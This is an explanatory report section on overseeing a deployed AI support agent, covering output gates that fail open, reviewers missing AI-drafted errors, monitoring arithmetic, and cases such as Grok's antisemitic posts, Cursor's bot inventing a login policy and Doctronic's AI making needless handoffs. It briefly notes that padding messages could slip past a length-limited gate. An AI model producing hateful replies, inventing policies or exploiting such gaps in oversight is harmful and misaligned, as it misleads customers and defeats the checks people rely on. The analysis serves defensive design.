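Azure's filter fails open. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, Azure still returns the model's reply, unfiltered, with the usual success code. The only sign is an error message inside the response, "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this message, but an application that checks only the success code will show the reply to the customer. To fail closed, the retailer has to write code that checks for the error and holds the reply.

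The error can persist. A developer on Microsoft Tech Community, trying to block a Cantonese term for self-harm, reported that the filter "always" returned this error. One post can't show how often this happens, but the retailer should test that its filter is running before relying on it.

The retailer sends about 1,389 replies an hour. The table compares an ordinary hour, when the gate has a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-block rate, to an hour when the gate is down.

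| In one hour | Gate working | Gate down, fail open | Gate down, fail closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies customers receive | 0.07 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Acceptable replies withheld | 14 | 0 | 1,388 |

If the gate fails open for an hour, there is about a 75% chance that at least one customer receives a harmful reply. If it fails closed, the service stops and employees would have to take over about 278 conversations, assuming five replies per conversation. At ten minutes each, those conversations would keep 46 people busy for the hour.

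On average, failing closed is worthwhile only if a harmful reply is more than 999 times as bad as a withheld good one. The threshold for the working gate was about 10.5. If a shop's harmful replies are mostly small mistakes about deliveries, failing open for an hour may be the better choice. Failing closed could easily be better for an agent that gives medical advice.

This comparison assumes that harmful replies are as rare during the failure as at other times. That is wrong if an attacker can cause the failure, for instance by sending a message too long for the gate to process. Uber's system rejects over-long inputs, about 2.1% of its traffic, before they reach the gate's model. Pal and colleagues don't say whether those messages are blocked or go through unchecked. If they go through, an attacker could get past the gate by padding a message with filler.

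Short delays can matter as much as a full outage. Suppose the retailer gives the gate 100 ms to answer, and 1% of checks take longer. Over a month that affects 10,000 replies, as many as an outage of about seven hours. If t is the share of checks that time out, m the gate's miss rate and f its false-block rate, then

**miss rate when failing open = m + t × (1 − m)**

**false-block rate when failing closed = f + t × (1 − f)**

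Failing open raises the miss rate from 5% to 5.95%, so about 10 more harmful replies get through each month. Failing closed nearly doubles the false-block rate, from 1% to 1.99%, and withholds about 9,900 more good replies. A longer time limit would reduce both increases, but the few customers whose checks are slow would wait longer.

The retailer can also fail closed only for the replies most likely to be harmful. Suppose a tenth of its replies concern refunds, warranties or product safety, and these include 80% of the harmful ones. If only these fail closed, an hour's outage withholds about 139 replies and lets through 0.3 harmful ones on average, compared with 1.4 if everything fails open. The software has to identify these replies without the broken gate, but it could use simple signals, such as the help topic the customer selected or whether the agent called the refund tool.

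## People reviewing replies before or after they are sent

Employees can also check replies, either by approving each draft before it is sent or by reading it afterwards. A person who approves drafts acts as a slow output gate, one that misses some errors, delays replies and costs money. The most useful evidence on how often reviewers miss errors comes from health care, where doctors already review messages drafted by language models.

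### Doctors approving AI-drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in a medicine's name and one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. Another overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

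PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies missed two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 missed each error. Between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four edited each one but left the error in. A company therefore can't judge its reviewers by how often they edit. Asking reviewers whether they trust the drafts doesn't help much either, since 90% of these doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

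The two-thirds figure is rough. For an error that 13 of 20 doctors missed, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 82%. Four errors are also a small sample of what can go wrong. No real patient was waiting for an answer, so the doctors may have taken less care than usual. All of them worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the same warning signs when writing their own replies.

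In real clinics, staff seem much less willing to use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health workers in New York and found overall use of 19.4%. The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that never got a response, which gave staff more to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots had to edit nearly all drafts before sending them and did not consistently save time. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations suggests this is partly because the drafts often missed clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

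These findings matter for staff time, because correcting a poor draft can take as long as writing a reply. They are weak evidence that clinicians catch dangerous errors, because a doctor may discard a draft for being long or generic and still approve a fluent one that is wrong.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. Biro and colleagues think it contributed to the missed errors, along with heavy workloads and a habit of settling on the first plausible diagnosis. They also suggest the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

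This explanation makes sense, because someone who has approved hundreds of good drafts has learned that careful reading takes time and almost never changes the outcome. But Biro and colleagues did not vary the share of faulty drafts, so we can't tell from their study how much this mattered. Errors were fairly common in the drafts their doctors reviewed, appearing in 22% of them.

A reviewer at the retailer would see far fewer. At one minute per reply, an employee can read about 9,900 replies in a month, about 10 of them harmful. If a gate with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-block rate screens the replies first, about 1 in 20,000 of those the reviewer reads is harmful, or about one every two months. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 99.995% of the time. If rare errors do make people less attentive, reviewers will miss a larger share of the harmful replies that reach them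 as the gate improves.

### Reading Therabot's messages after delivery

Reviewing messages after delivery removes the delay. Researchers at Dartmouth did this in a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on a language model, and published the results in NEJM AI in March 2025. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to Therabot (106 people) or a waiting list (104). For four weeks, the Therabot group got daily prompts to use the chatbot, and afterwards they could continue using it if they wished.

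In the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from the chatbot, Therabot, such as medical advice. Safety concerns could arise even when Therabot's reply was acceptable, because the user needed help from a person, so a gate that checks only for bad replies would miss such cases.

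The thirteen corrections, about one for every eight users, include only the replies that staff recognised as inappropriate. If staff missed two-thirds of the inappropriate replies, as the doctors did with planted errors, there would have been 39 in total.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms improved significantly among Therabot's users. Staff supervised the chatbot, and the trial had no group that used it unsupervised, so it can't show how much the supervision helped or what would happen without it.

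Correcting replies after they are sent also suits therapy better than many other services. Users came back to Therabot over several weeks, and staff could reach them. A shop customer may read one wrong answer about a warranty, act on it and never return to the chat.

### Utah's plan to relax review of AI prescriptions

Doctronic, an American health technology company, is testing an AI system that renews existing prescriptions in Utah. The system asks the patient about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe controlled substances, start new treatments or change a dose. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (October 2026) describes a similar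 plan for Nolla Health, whose system issues new prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments.

| Doctors' review | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| After it goes out | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Daily, for 500 patients |
| By sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Weekly |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety, not just reach 250 patients, before it moves to the second phase. The review plan in the agreement lists what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score.

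Press accounts of the thresholds differ. Medical Economics (2026) gives the first threshold as 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement lists nine classes, so that would mean 2,250 reviews. A threshold of 250 patients in total, each renewing one prescription, would average little more than one review for each of the roughly 190 drugs Doctronic can renew. The per-class threshold would therefore give far more evidence about the less common medicines.

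If doctors find no unsafe renewals among the first 250 patients, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe renewals is 1.2% by the rule of three, assuming the doctors catch every unsafe renewal. If they miss two-thirds of them, the bound is 3.6%.

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that in the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor then reviewed these cases. At least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it.

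For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended 720 renewals. The first doctor approved about 655 of them, and about 22 got neither doctor's approval. The first doctor questioned the other 9%, which is some evidence that doctors weren't approving everything automatically. But the second doctor saw only those cases, so this step could raise the approval rate and not lower it, and an unsafe renewal that the first doctor approved would count as a success.

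Doctronic's own physicians supplied these judgements, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for Utah's medical board, state officials say that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a better comparison than perfect agreement, because doctors differ over borderline cases. However, the doctors judged renewals on information the AI had gathered. If it never asked about a new symptom, the AI and the doctors could all wrongly approve the renewal because they didn't know about it. Having some doctors interview patients themselves, without seeing the AI's recommendation, would test for this.

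About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic itself analysed the cases where its AI and the doctors disagreed and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Officials later removed one drug from the list.

The AI also erred towards caution. It passed 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those handoffs unnecessary, or about 87 per 1,000 requests. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would be convenient for patients, but the first-phase results would be weaker evidence for the changed system because doctors reviewed the original one. The state has said it is in no hurry for such a change. After seven months the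 pilot was still in its first phase, so there are no results yet from relaxed review.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying the programme was already safe because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. The results from Biro and colleagues suggest that a doctor's review doesn't guarantee safety. The first phase's safety depends on how many unsafe renewals the reviewers catch, and the published agreement rates don't measure that.

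Doctronic's reviewers also have a different task from someone who approves chat messages, because they decide whether an action should go ahead. A doctor can stop a prescription completely before it reaches the pharmacy. After that, a pharmacist can still question it, and a quick reviewer may reach the patient before they have taken much of a 90-day supply. A false statement, by contrast, does its harm as soon as the customer believes it. A high agreement rate on renewals also doesn't show that everything the AI told patients during the process was true.

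### Reviewing only the doubtful replies

Reviewing all of the retailer's 1,000,000 monthly replies at one minute each would take 16,667 hours, the work of about 101 employees. On average, 23 people would have to be reading at any moment, day and night. A conversation with five replies would last at least five minutes longer.

Alternatively, people can review only the replies that the gate flags. At the same error rates, it flags 10,940 replies a month, of which 950 are harmful. Reading all the flagged replies takes 182 hours. The gate flags only about 15 an hour, but somebody still has to be on duty at night.

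In the table, reviewers are assumed to miss two-thirds of harmful replies and never reject a good one. In the last row, an employee takes over the conversation for ten minutes and answers without seeing the AI's draft.

| Design | Staff hours a month | Harmful AI replies received |
|---|---|---|
| Employee approves every reply, no gate | 16,667 | 667 |
| Gate flags replies, employee approves or rejects them | 182 | 683 |
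| Gate blocks replies, nobody reviews them | 0 | 50 |
| Gate blocks replies, employee answers instead | 1,823 | 50 |

Reviewing only the flagged replies stops nearly as many harmful ones as reviewing everything, in about 1% of the hours. In the third row, inattentive reviewers release 9,990 good replies that the gate would have blocked, but also 633 harmful ones. On these numbers, blocking all flagged replies without review is better if releasing a harmful reply is more than about 16 times as bad as withholding a good one.

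The outcome depends heavily on the reviewers' miss rate. They might do much better with flagged replies, because almost 1 in 11 is harmful and the gate can highlight the suspicious sentence. If they missed only 10%, customers would receive 145 harmful replies instead of 683. Employees who take over the conversation aren't swayed by a plausible draft, but this takes ten times as many hours and they will make some mistakes of their own.

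More generally, if m is the gate's miss rate, h the reviewer's miss rate on flagged replies and H the reviewer's miss rate when reading everything, reviewing only flagged replies lets through fewer harmful ones when

**m + (1 − m) × h < H**

Reviewing every reply stops more harmful ones than reviewing only flagged replies when the reviewers have information the gate lacks. In the earlier example of the outdated returns article, the gate missed 33.5% of harmful replies. People who read only flagged replies would miss at least that share, however careful they were. Employees who knew the current policy might miss only 20%, even when reading every reply.

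Whether it is worth paying someone to read a reply, compared with sending it unread, depends on the damage it could do:

**break-even damage = cost of one review / (share of reviewed replies that are harmful × share of those the reviewer stops)**

Suppose each review costs $0.50 and reviewers stop a third of the harmful replies they read. Reviewing every reply is then worth the cost only if the average harmful reply does more than $1,500 of damage. For reviewing only flagged replies, the threshold is about $17. Few mistakes about returns cost $1,500, but some wrong medical advice does far more harm than that.

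Full review also makes more sense when there is little to read. Checking 250 cases at five minutes each takes about 21 hours, which even a small company can manage when it launches an agent. Utah's phases likewise put the most review at the start, when there are few patients and nobody knows how the system will behave.

### How far the results apply to support staff

None of these studies tested support staff, so the two-thirds miss rate may not apply to them. Their task is often easier. A doctor had to recognise a pattern of symptoms that the draft had ignored to catch the ketoacidosis error, whereas a retail employee can catch a wrong 60-day returns period by comparing the reply with the policy, which the software can display beside it.

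Other differences may make support employees more likely than the doctors to miss a harmful reply. Doctors have years of training and are professionally responsible for what they send. A support employee may be new, may have a target for replies per hour, and will see harmful replies much less often than the doctors did. The general finding probably carries over, since trusting a fluent and usually correct draft is not specific to medicine, but the effect could be larger or smaller.

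The retailer can use Biro and colleagues' method to measure how often its own reviewers miss errors. It adds false drafts to the review queue, and its software discards them after the reviewer decides, so no customer receives one. If reviewers miss 30 of 100, the 95% interval for their miss rate is about 22% to 40%. The false drafts should copy mistakes the agent has actually made, because crude ones would be too easy to spot. Planting them may also keep reviewers alert, so the miss rate could rise again if the retailer stopped.

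## Logging, monitoring and the harm done before anyone reacts

Tests, gates and reviewers all miss some harmful replies, so a few reach customers. The agent keeps answering customers while the fault is present, so more harmful replies can follow until the company finds the fault and stops it. To find it, the company has to record conversations, choose some to check, grade them and notice when something is wrong.

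### What the log has to contain

To judge the headphones reply, a reviewer needs the delivery date the agent saw, the returns article it read, the tools it called and the gate's decision. The log should also record the exact version of the model and its instructions, or nobody can tell which update caused a fault.

These records often sit in separate systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists fragmented logging as an obstacle organisations face. For its report, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants described a lack of trusted standards, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The report collects opinions and published work, so it shows what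 kinds of problem people run into but not how common each one is.

The retailer can avoid some of the fragmentation by giving each conversation a number that the agent, the gate and the order system all store. It should also save a copy of the order record as it stood when the agent replied, because the record may have changed by the time someone reviews the conversation.

### The privacy cost of keeping conversations

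Customers tell a support agent their addresses, their money troubles and sometimes their illnesses. The more of this a company logs, the more a thief or a curious employee can read. Removing names doesn't fully solve the problem, because timestamps and details of what an agent did could be enough for an outsider to identify its user, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. Privacy law and promises to customers can also stop a company from sharing its logs with outside reviewers.

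Uber limits the risk by keeping the text of only a sample of interactions, but a company that does this can't find everyone who received a particular false statement. If the retailer keeps 1% of its conversations and then learns that the agent gave 125 customers a false warranty promise, it will probably find the text of only one or two of those promises.

The retailer could instead keep all the text for 30 days, then delete it and keep only a record of which articles and tools the agent used in each conversation. If a customer complained about a warranty promise three months later, the retailer could still list everyone whose conversation used the warranty article and send them a correction. Many of them would have received a correct answer and wouldn't need the message.

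### How Instacart grades its support chats

A person or a program then has to grade the conversations. Wu's *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* describes how Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, uses language models to do this. Its system grades whole chats on true-or-false criteria in five areas: understanding the question, correctness, efficiency, customer satisfaction and compliance. Instacart found that true-or-false grades were more consistent than grades from 1 to 10 and closer to people's judgements.

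Instacart tried three ways of using models to grade its chatbot's conversations. In the first, a model grades the chat once. In the second, the model then reconsiders its grade. In the third, one model criticises the chatbot as a demanding customer would, a second defends it without seeing the criticism, and a third reads the chat and both arguments before deciding the grade. Like DoorDash and Airbnb, Instacart calibrated its system against people's grades.

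The debate method was nearly perfect at judging professionalism, such as tone and politeness, and over 90% accurate on criteria that depend on knowing how Instacart works. For example, a customer might report that the shopper's card was declined and mention paying with a digital wallet. Instacart's shoppers pay with company cards, so a reply about the customer's wallet wouldn't address the declined card. Conciseness was hardest to grade because people disagree about it, and the models were often stricter than people. Instacart uses the conciseness grade only to spot large changes.

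Wu doesn't say how many chats the 90% figure is based on, or give separate rates for missed failures and false alarms. If few chats fail, the judge could be missing most of the failures and still reach 90%.

Instacart samples live chats by topic and shows the results on a dashboard, with a section for failed chats sorted by reason. In one failed chat, a customer could not reach their shopper and asked for a representative. The chatbot offered to try to help first. When the customer wrote "Continue where we left off", it repeated its message. The system flagged the repetition and the failure to follow the conversation, and Instacart changed the chatbot to handle such requests better. Wu says this reduced inefficient chats but doesn't say by how much.

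To find problems that no fixed criterion covered, Jia and colleagues at DoorDash first read thousands of transcripts. They then had an LLM judge answer open-ended questions about the quality of live chats, and turned the most frequent problems into fixed checks. Employees also read a random sample of transcripts, which can reveal problems the judge misses.

### How many harmful replies come before the first catch

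Suppose reviewers read a random share s of replies and recognise a share d of the harmful ones they read. The chance that they catch any given harmful reply is s × d. Let N be the average number of harmful replies sent up to and including the first one caught. The first harmful reply always counts, and if the reviewers don't catch it, the count effectively starts again:

**N = 1 + (1 − s × d) × N**

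Solving for N gives

**N = 1 / (s × d)**

If the retailer reviews 1% of replies and its reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful ones, N is 1 / (0.01 × 0.8) = 125. With no gate, the agent sends about 33 harmful replies a day, so the reviewers take about four days on average to catch one. Half the time they catch one within the first 87 harmful replies, but one time in 20 they miss more than 370 in a row, which takes 11 days.

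The average also depends on how attentive the reviewers are. If they missed two-thirds of harmful replies, as the doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues did, N would rise to 300, or nine days.

N, the average number of harmful replies sent before reviewers catch one, doesn't depend on how common the failure is. If a false promise appears only ten times a month, reviewers still catch the first one after 125 on average, but this takes about a year. A gate that stops 95% of harmful replies also delays detection. It leaves 50 a month for reviewers to find, so the first catch takes two and a half months on average.

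Screening every reply with an LLM judge can shorten the search considerably. The table assumes that the judge misses 30% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones. It also assumes that an employee takes a minute to read a reply and recognises 80% of the harmful ones.

| What employees read | Staff hours a month | Average harmful replies up to the first catch | Average time, with no gate |
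|---|---|---|---|
| A random 1% of replies | 167 | 125 | 4 days |
| A random 10% of replies | 1,667 | 12.5 | 9 hours |
| Every reply the judge flags | 178 | 1.8 | About 1 hour |

Reviewers can read the replies the judge flags in about the same time as the 1% sample, and they find the first harmful reply after about two have been sent, instead of 125. But this works only for failures the judge can detect. If the judge uses the same outdated returns article as the agent, it may never flag the false 60-day promise. The retailer could split its reviewers' time equally between the two methods. It would then take about four harmful replies to catch a failure the judge can detect, and about 250 to catch one it never flags.

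Reviewing more replies on the riskiest topics also helps. Suppose again that refunds, warranties and product safety account for a tenth of replies and 80% of the harmful ones. If employees spend 8,000 of their 10,000 monthly reviews on these topics, they will catch the first harmful reply there after the agent has sent an average of about 16 harmful ones. On all other topics, the average rises to about 560. The retailer must correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall rate of harmful replies, or its estimate will be far too high.

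Customers also receive harmful replies between the first catch and the repair. If r is the number of harmful replies a day,

**harmful replies before the repair = 1 / (s × d) + r × (days before someone reads the reply + days to repair)**

If employees read sampled replies two days after the agent sends them, and the repair takes one more day, the retailer's total is 125 + 33 × 3, or about 225 harmful replies. Once reviewers catch the first failure early, these delays account for most of the harm. Even with the judge and someone reading its flags the same day, the agent would still send about 100 harmful replies if the repair took three days.

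This assumes the company acts on the first failure it finds. If it waits for three similar failures to be sure of a pattern, the first term triples to 375.

### Why a block count is not an error rate

Companies often watch the share of replies their gate blocks, because software can count blocks without anyone grading a reply. But as Pal and colleagues warn, this share is not an error rate. With b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-block rate,

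**share of replies blocked = b × (1 − m) + (1 − b) × f**

If 0.1% of replies are harmful, and the retailer's gate misses 5% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of good replies, it blocks 1.09% of all replies. If that rises to 2.09%, the gate may be blocking twice as many good replies, or the agent may be producing nearly 12 times as many harmful ones. The retailer can't tell from the block rate alone whether to fix the gate or the agent.

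The daily count of blocked replies can also stay almost the same when the gate fails badly. If the gate caught no harmful replies but still blocked 1% of good ones, it would block about 333 replies a day instead of 365, a difference that chance alone can produce.

Uber's warning also applies to disagreements between two versions of a gate's policy. When one version allows a message and the other blocks it, exactly one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Suppose two versions disagree on 500 of 100,000 messages, and people find that the new version is right in 400 of those cases. The new version makes 300 fewer errors than the old one, but its total number of errors is still unknown. It makes at least 100, and could make thousands more on messages that both versions get wrong.

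### What sets off an alert, and who can stop the agent

An alert needs a normal level to compare with. Participants in the NIST workshops said that setting this baseline, and deciding which deviations should trigger action, is an unsolved problem. If the LLM judge from the table grades every reply, it will flag about 15 of the retailer's 1,389 replies in an ordinary hour. An alert set at 27 flags an hour would then go off by chance about twice a month.

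A fault that makes 10% of replies harmful raises the hourly count of flags to about 110 and sets off the alert within the first hour. A fault that makes 1% harmful raises the count only to about 23 on average, so it reaches the alert level in roughly one hour out of four. A daily count would make this smaller fault obvious, with about 560 flags instead of 357, but by the end of the day about 333 customers would have received harmful replies.

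Customers' reports are a less reliable trigger. One workshop participant told NIST that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy. A customer who has just received a false promise of a refund may be happy with it, and so may not report it.

Someone also has to act on an alert. Another participant said it was unclear what organisations planned to do when they detected an anomaly. At the retailer, the employee on duty should be able to pause the agent without first finding a manager. Pausing it for an hour when a tenth of replies are harmful prevents about 139 harmful replies and withholds about 1,250 good ones. The pause is worthwhile if sending a harmful reply is more than nine times as bad as withholding a good one, and that ratio must be higher if the alert might be false. When the fault affects only refunds, the employee can pause only that topic.

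### Grok's 16 hours

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly answers posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated software upstream of its chatbot, Grok, and accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. They told Grok to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the post engaging.

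According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values. Grok also echoed hateful posts from earlier in a thread instead of refusing to respond to them. Some of its replies contained Nazi references even though no user had asked for them.

xAI says it noticed bad replies on the morning of July 8 and began investigating immediately. Its engineers ran experiments, including removing parts of the instructions, to find the lines responsible. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot, so the shutdown came at about 3 p.m. Pacific time. xAI later removed the old code, restructured the system and published Grok's new instructions.

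If xAI noticed the problem at 8 a.m., the company took nine hours to detect it and another seven to stop it. Engadget doesn't give the exact time of detection, the number of harmful replies or the reason Grok kept posting during the investigation. A company can pause a public chatbot before finding the cause, which may take hours.

Suppose a fault at the retailer followed the same timetable and made one reply in 20 harmful. Customers would receive about 1,110 harmful replies in 16 hours, about 490 of them after someone noticed the fault. If the employee on duty paused the agent within 15 minutes of the discovery, that 490 would fall to about 17.

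The retailer might also take longer to notice, because only one customer sees each of its replies, whereas Grok posts in public, where thousands of people can see a bad reply and complain. The log can store the full text that the model receives, and software can raise an alert whenever the instructions in that text change without an approved release. This would catch a change that enters through other software, as xAI's did, even if nobody has edited the agent's own instructions.

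### Flags that allegedly led to nothing

A system can also detect danger repeatedly without anyone acting on it. In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine allege that this happened at OpenAI. Adam, who was 16, died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image he sent. They say it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. They allege that OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text.

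The complaint also alleges that a photo Adam uploaded on the day he died, which showed preparations for suicide, scored 0% for self-harm risk. His parents argue that OpenAI could have found clear warning signs by analysing whole conversations. If the numbers are right, a rule that counted flags for each user would have been more useful than one that judged each message separately.

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. OpenAI also said in the filing that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. The company argues that he broke its terms of use and deliberately got around its safety filters,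 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context.

The case is still in court. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered it coordinated with similar lawsuits, 13 in total according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by December 1. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

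Whatever the court decides, acting on every flag would be difficult at ChatGPT's scale. It had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If a system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 each week, OpenAI would have 900,000 false alarms to review. At ten minutes each, that would take about 3,750 full-time employees, who would be reading very private conversations. Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert cited in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*, also says human moderation would raise privacy concerns.

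A company can reserve human review for users with repeated, high-confidence flags and use automatic responses for the rest. It could end a dangerous line of conversation or show a crisis hotline without an employee reading anything. Since September 2025, OpenAI has offered parental controls that include safety notifications to parents about their teenagers' use. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says the company also planned to let adults name a trusted contact who would be notified when they might need support. These notifications can alert someone who can help, but a false alarm could reveal a private conversation to a relative.

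### Turning a failure into a test or a rule

Once the company has stopped a failure, it has to find the cause. If a reviewer at the retailer finds the false 60-day returns promise, developers can replay the conversation to check whether the agent retrieved an outdated article, misread the right one or ignored its instructions. If the article is wrong, rewording the instructions won't help. Jia and colleagues describe how DoorDash used the LLM judge's findings to correct misleading wording in help articles.

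A gate rule can protect customers while developers work on a fix. The retailer could block any reply that mentions a 60-day returns period, after checking the log for good replies the rule would also have blocked. It should remove the rule if the policy changes to 60 days.

The developers then use the failed conversation to test later versions. If the agent still fails in one run out of five, they need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. They should also vary the wording and the product, because a repair that works for headphones could still fail for kettles.

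The test should include the whole conversation when the failure depends on earlier messages. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* cites results that OpenAI published with GPT-5. On one measure of self-harm safety, GPT-4o scored 100% on single questions and 73.5% on conversations with several turns. OpenAI says it has since been developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

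Finally, the retailer should search the log for earlier replies with the same mistake and correct them. On the earlier figures, about 225 customers would have received a harmful reply before the repair was complete, and the reviewer would have found only one or two of those replies.

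## Public failures and the control that could have stopped them

When a company's controls miss a harmful reply, a customer, a journalist or a court sometimes makes it public. The table covers six such cases. Five involve chatbots that served customers or the public. The sixth involves AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, which also answer users directly. The last column is inference, because none of the operators has published a full account of its controls.

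| Case | What the system said | How long it lasted | Known controls | Control most likely to have stopped it (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022 | Passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling | Unknown; the airline admitted the error after three months | A link to the correct policy | Testing against the policy page |
| Tessa, 2023 | Diet advice, on an eating-disorder charity's service | Unknown; withdrawn about a day after a public complaint | A clinical trial of an earlier, scripted version | Retesting after the supplier's change |
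| MyCity, 2023–2026 | Employers could take workers' tips | Over two years, including 22 months after journalists exposed it | Some testing, warnings, weekly log reviews | Testing on basic legal questions |
| DPD, January 2024 | Swearing, and a poem mocking the company | About a day, by DPD's account | None published | Abuse filter and scope check |
| Cursor, April 2025 | A new login policy explained why users were logged out | Unknown; publicly corrected within hours | None published | Gate that blocks unsupported policy claims |
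| Google, 2026 | A publisher was known for dubious business practices | At least three weeks | Links to sources, a complaint form | Grounding check that confirms whom each source describes |

### Invented and misquoted policies

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes how Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule.

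A grounding check that compared the chatbot's reply with the page it linked to could have caught the contradiction, though a check that only measured similarity might have missed it. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. If the reply came from a fixed script, a gate was unnecessary, because an employee could have found the mistake by comparing the script with the policy before release.

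The case of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, is harder because there was no correct policy to compare the bot's answer with. In April 2025, some users were logged out when they switched devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that a support email signed "Sam" called this expected behaviour under a new policy. Sam was a bot, and the policy did not exist. A Cursor representative corrected the claim on Reddit three hours later, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Another AI bot causes a mess after inventing a company policy* (2025), but by then users were saying they had cancelled their subscriptions.

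Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that the cause appears to have been a software bug that affected slow connections. No help article could have described a bug the company had not yet found. A grounding check could therefore have stopped the reply only by blocking every policy claim that no document supported, which would also block true claims about unwritten policies. The bot would then have needed to say that it didn't know the cause, or hand the customer to an employee.

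In January 2026, a Google AI Overview falsely linked a Munich publisher to subscription traps and unexpected invoices. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about such practices, but the warning concerned another company and never mentioned the publisher. A check that only looked for each accusation somewhere in the sources could have found several of them and passed the overview. To catch the error, the check would also have had to confirm that the source was about the same company.

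All these statements were polite, so an abuse filter would probably have passed them. The same is true of MyCity's false legal advice.

### MyCity's known errors

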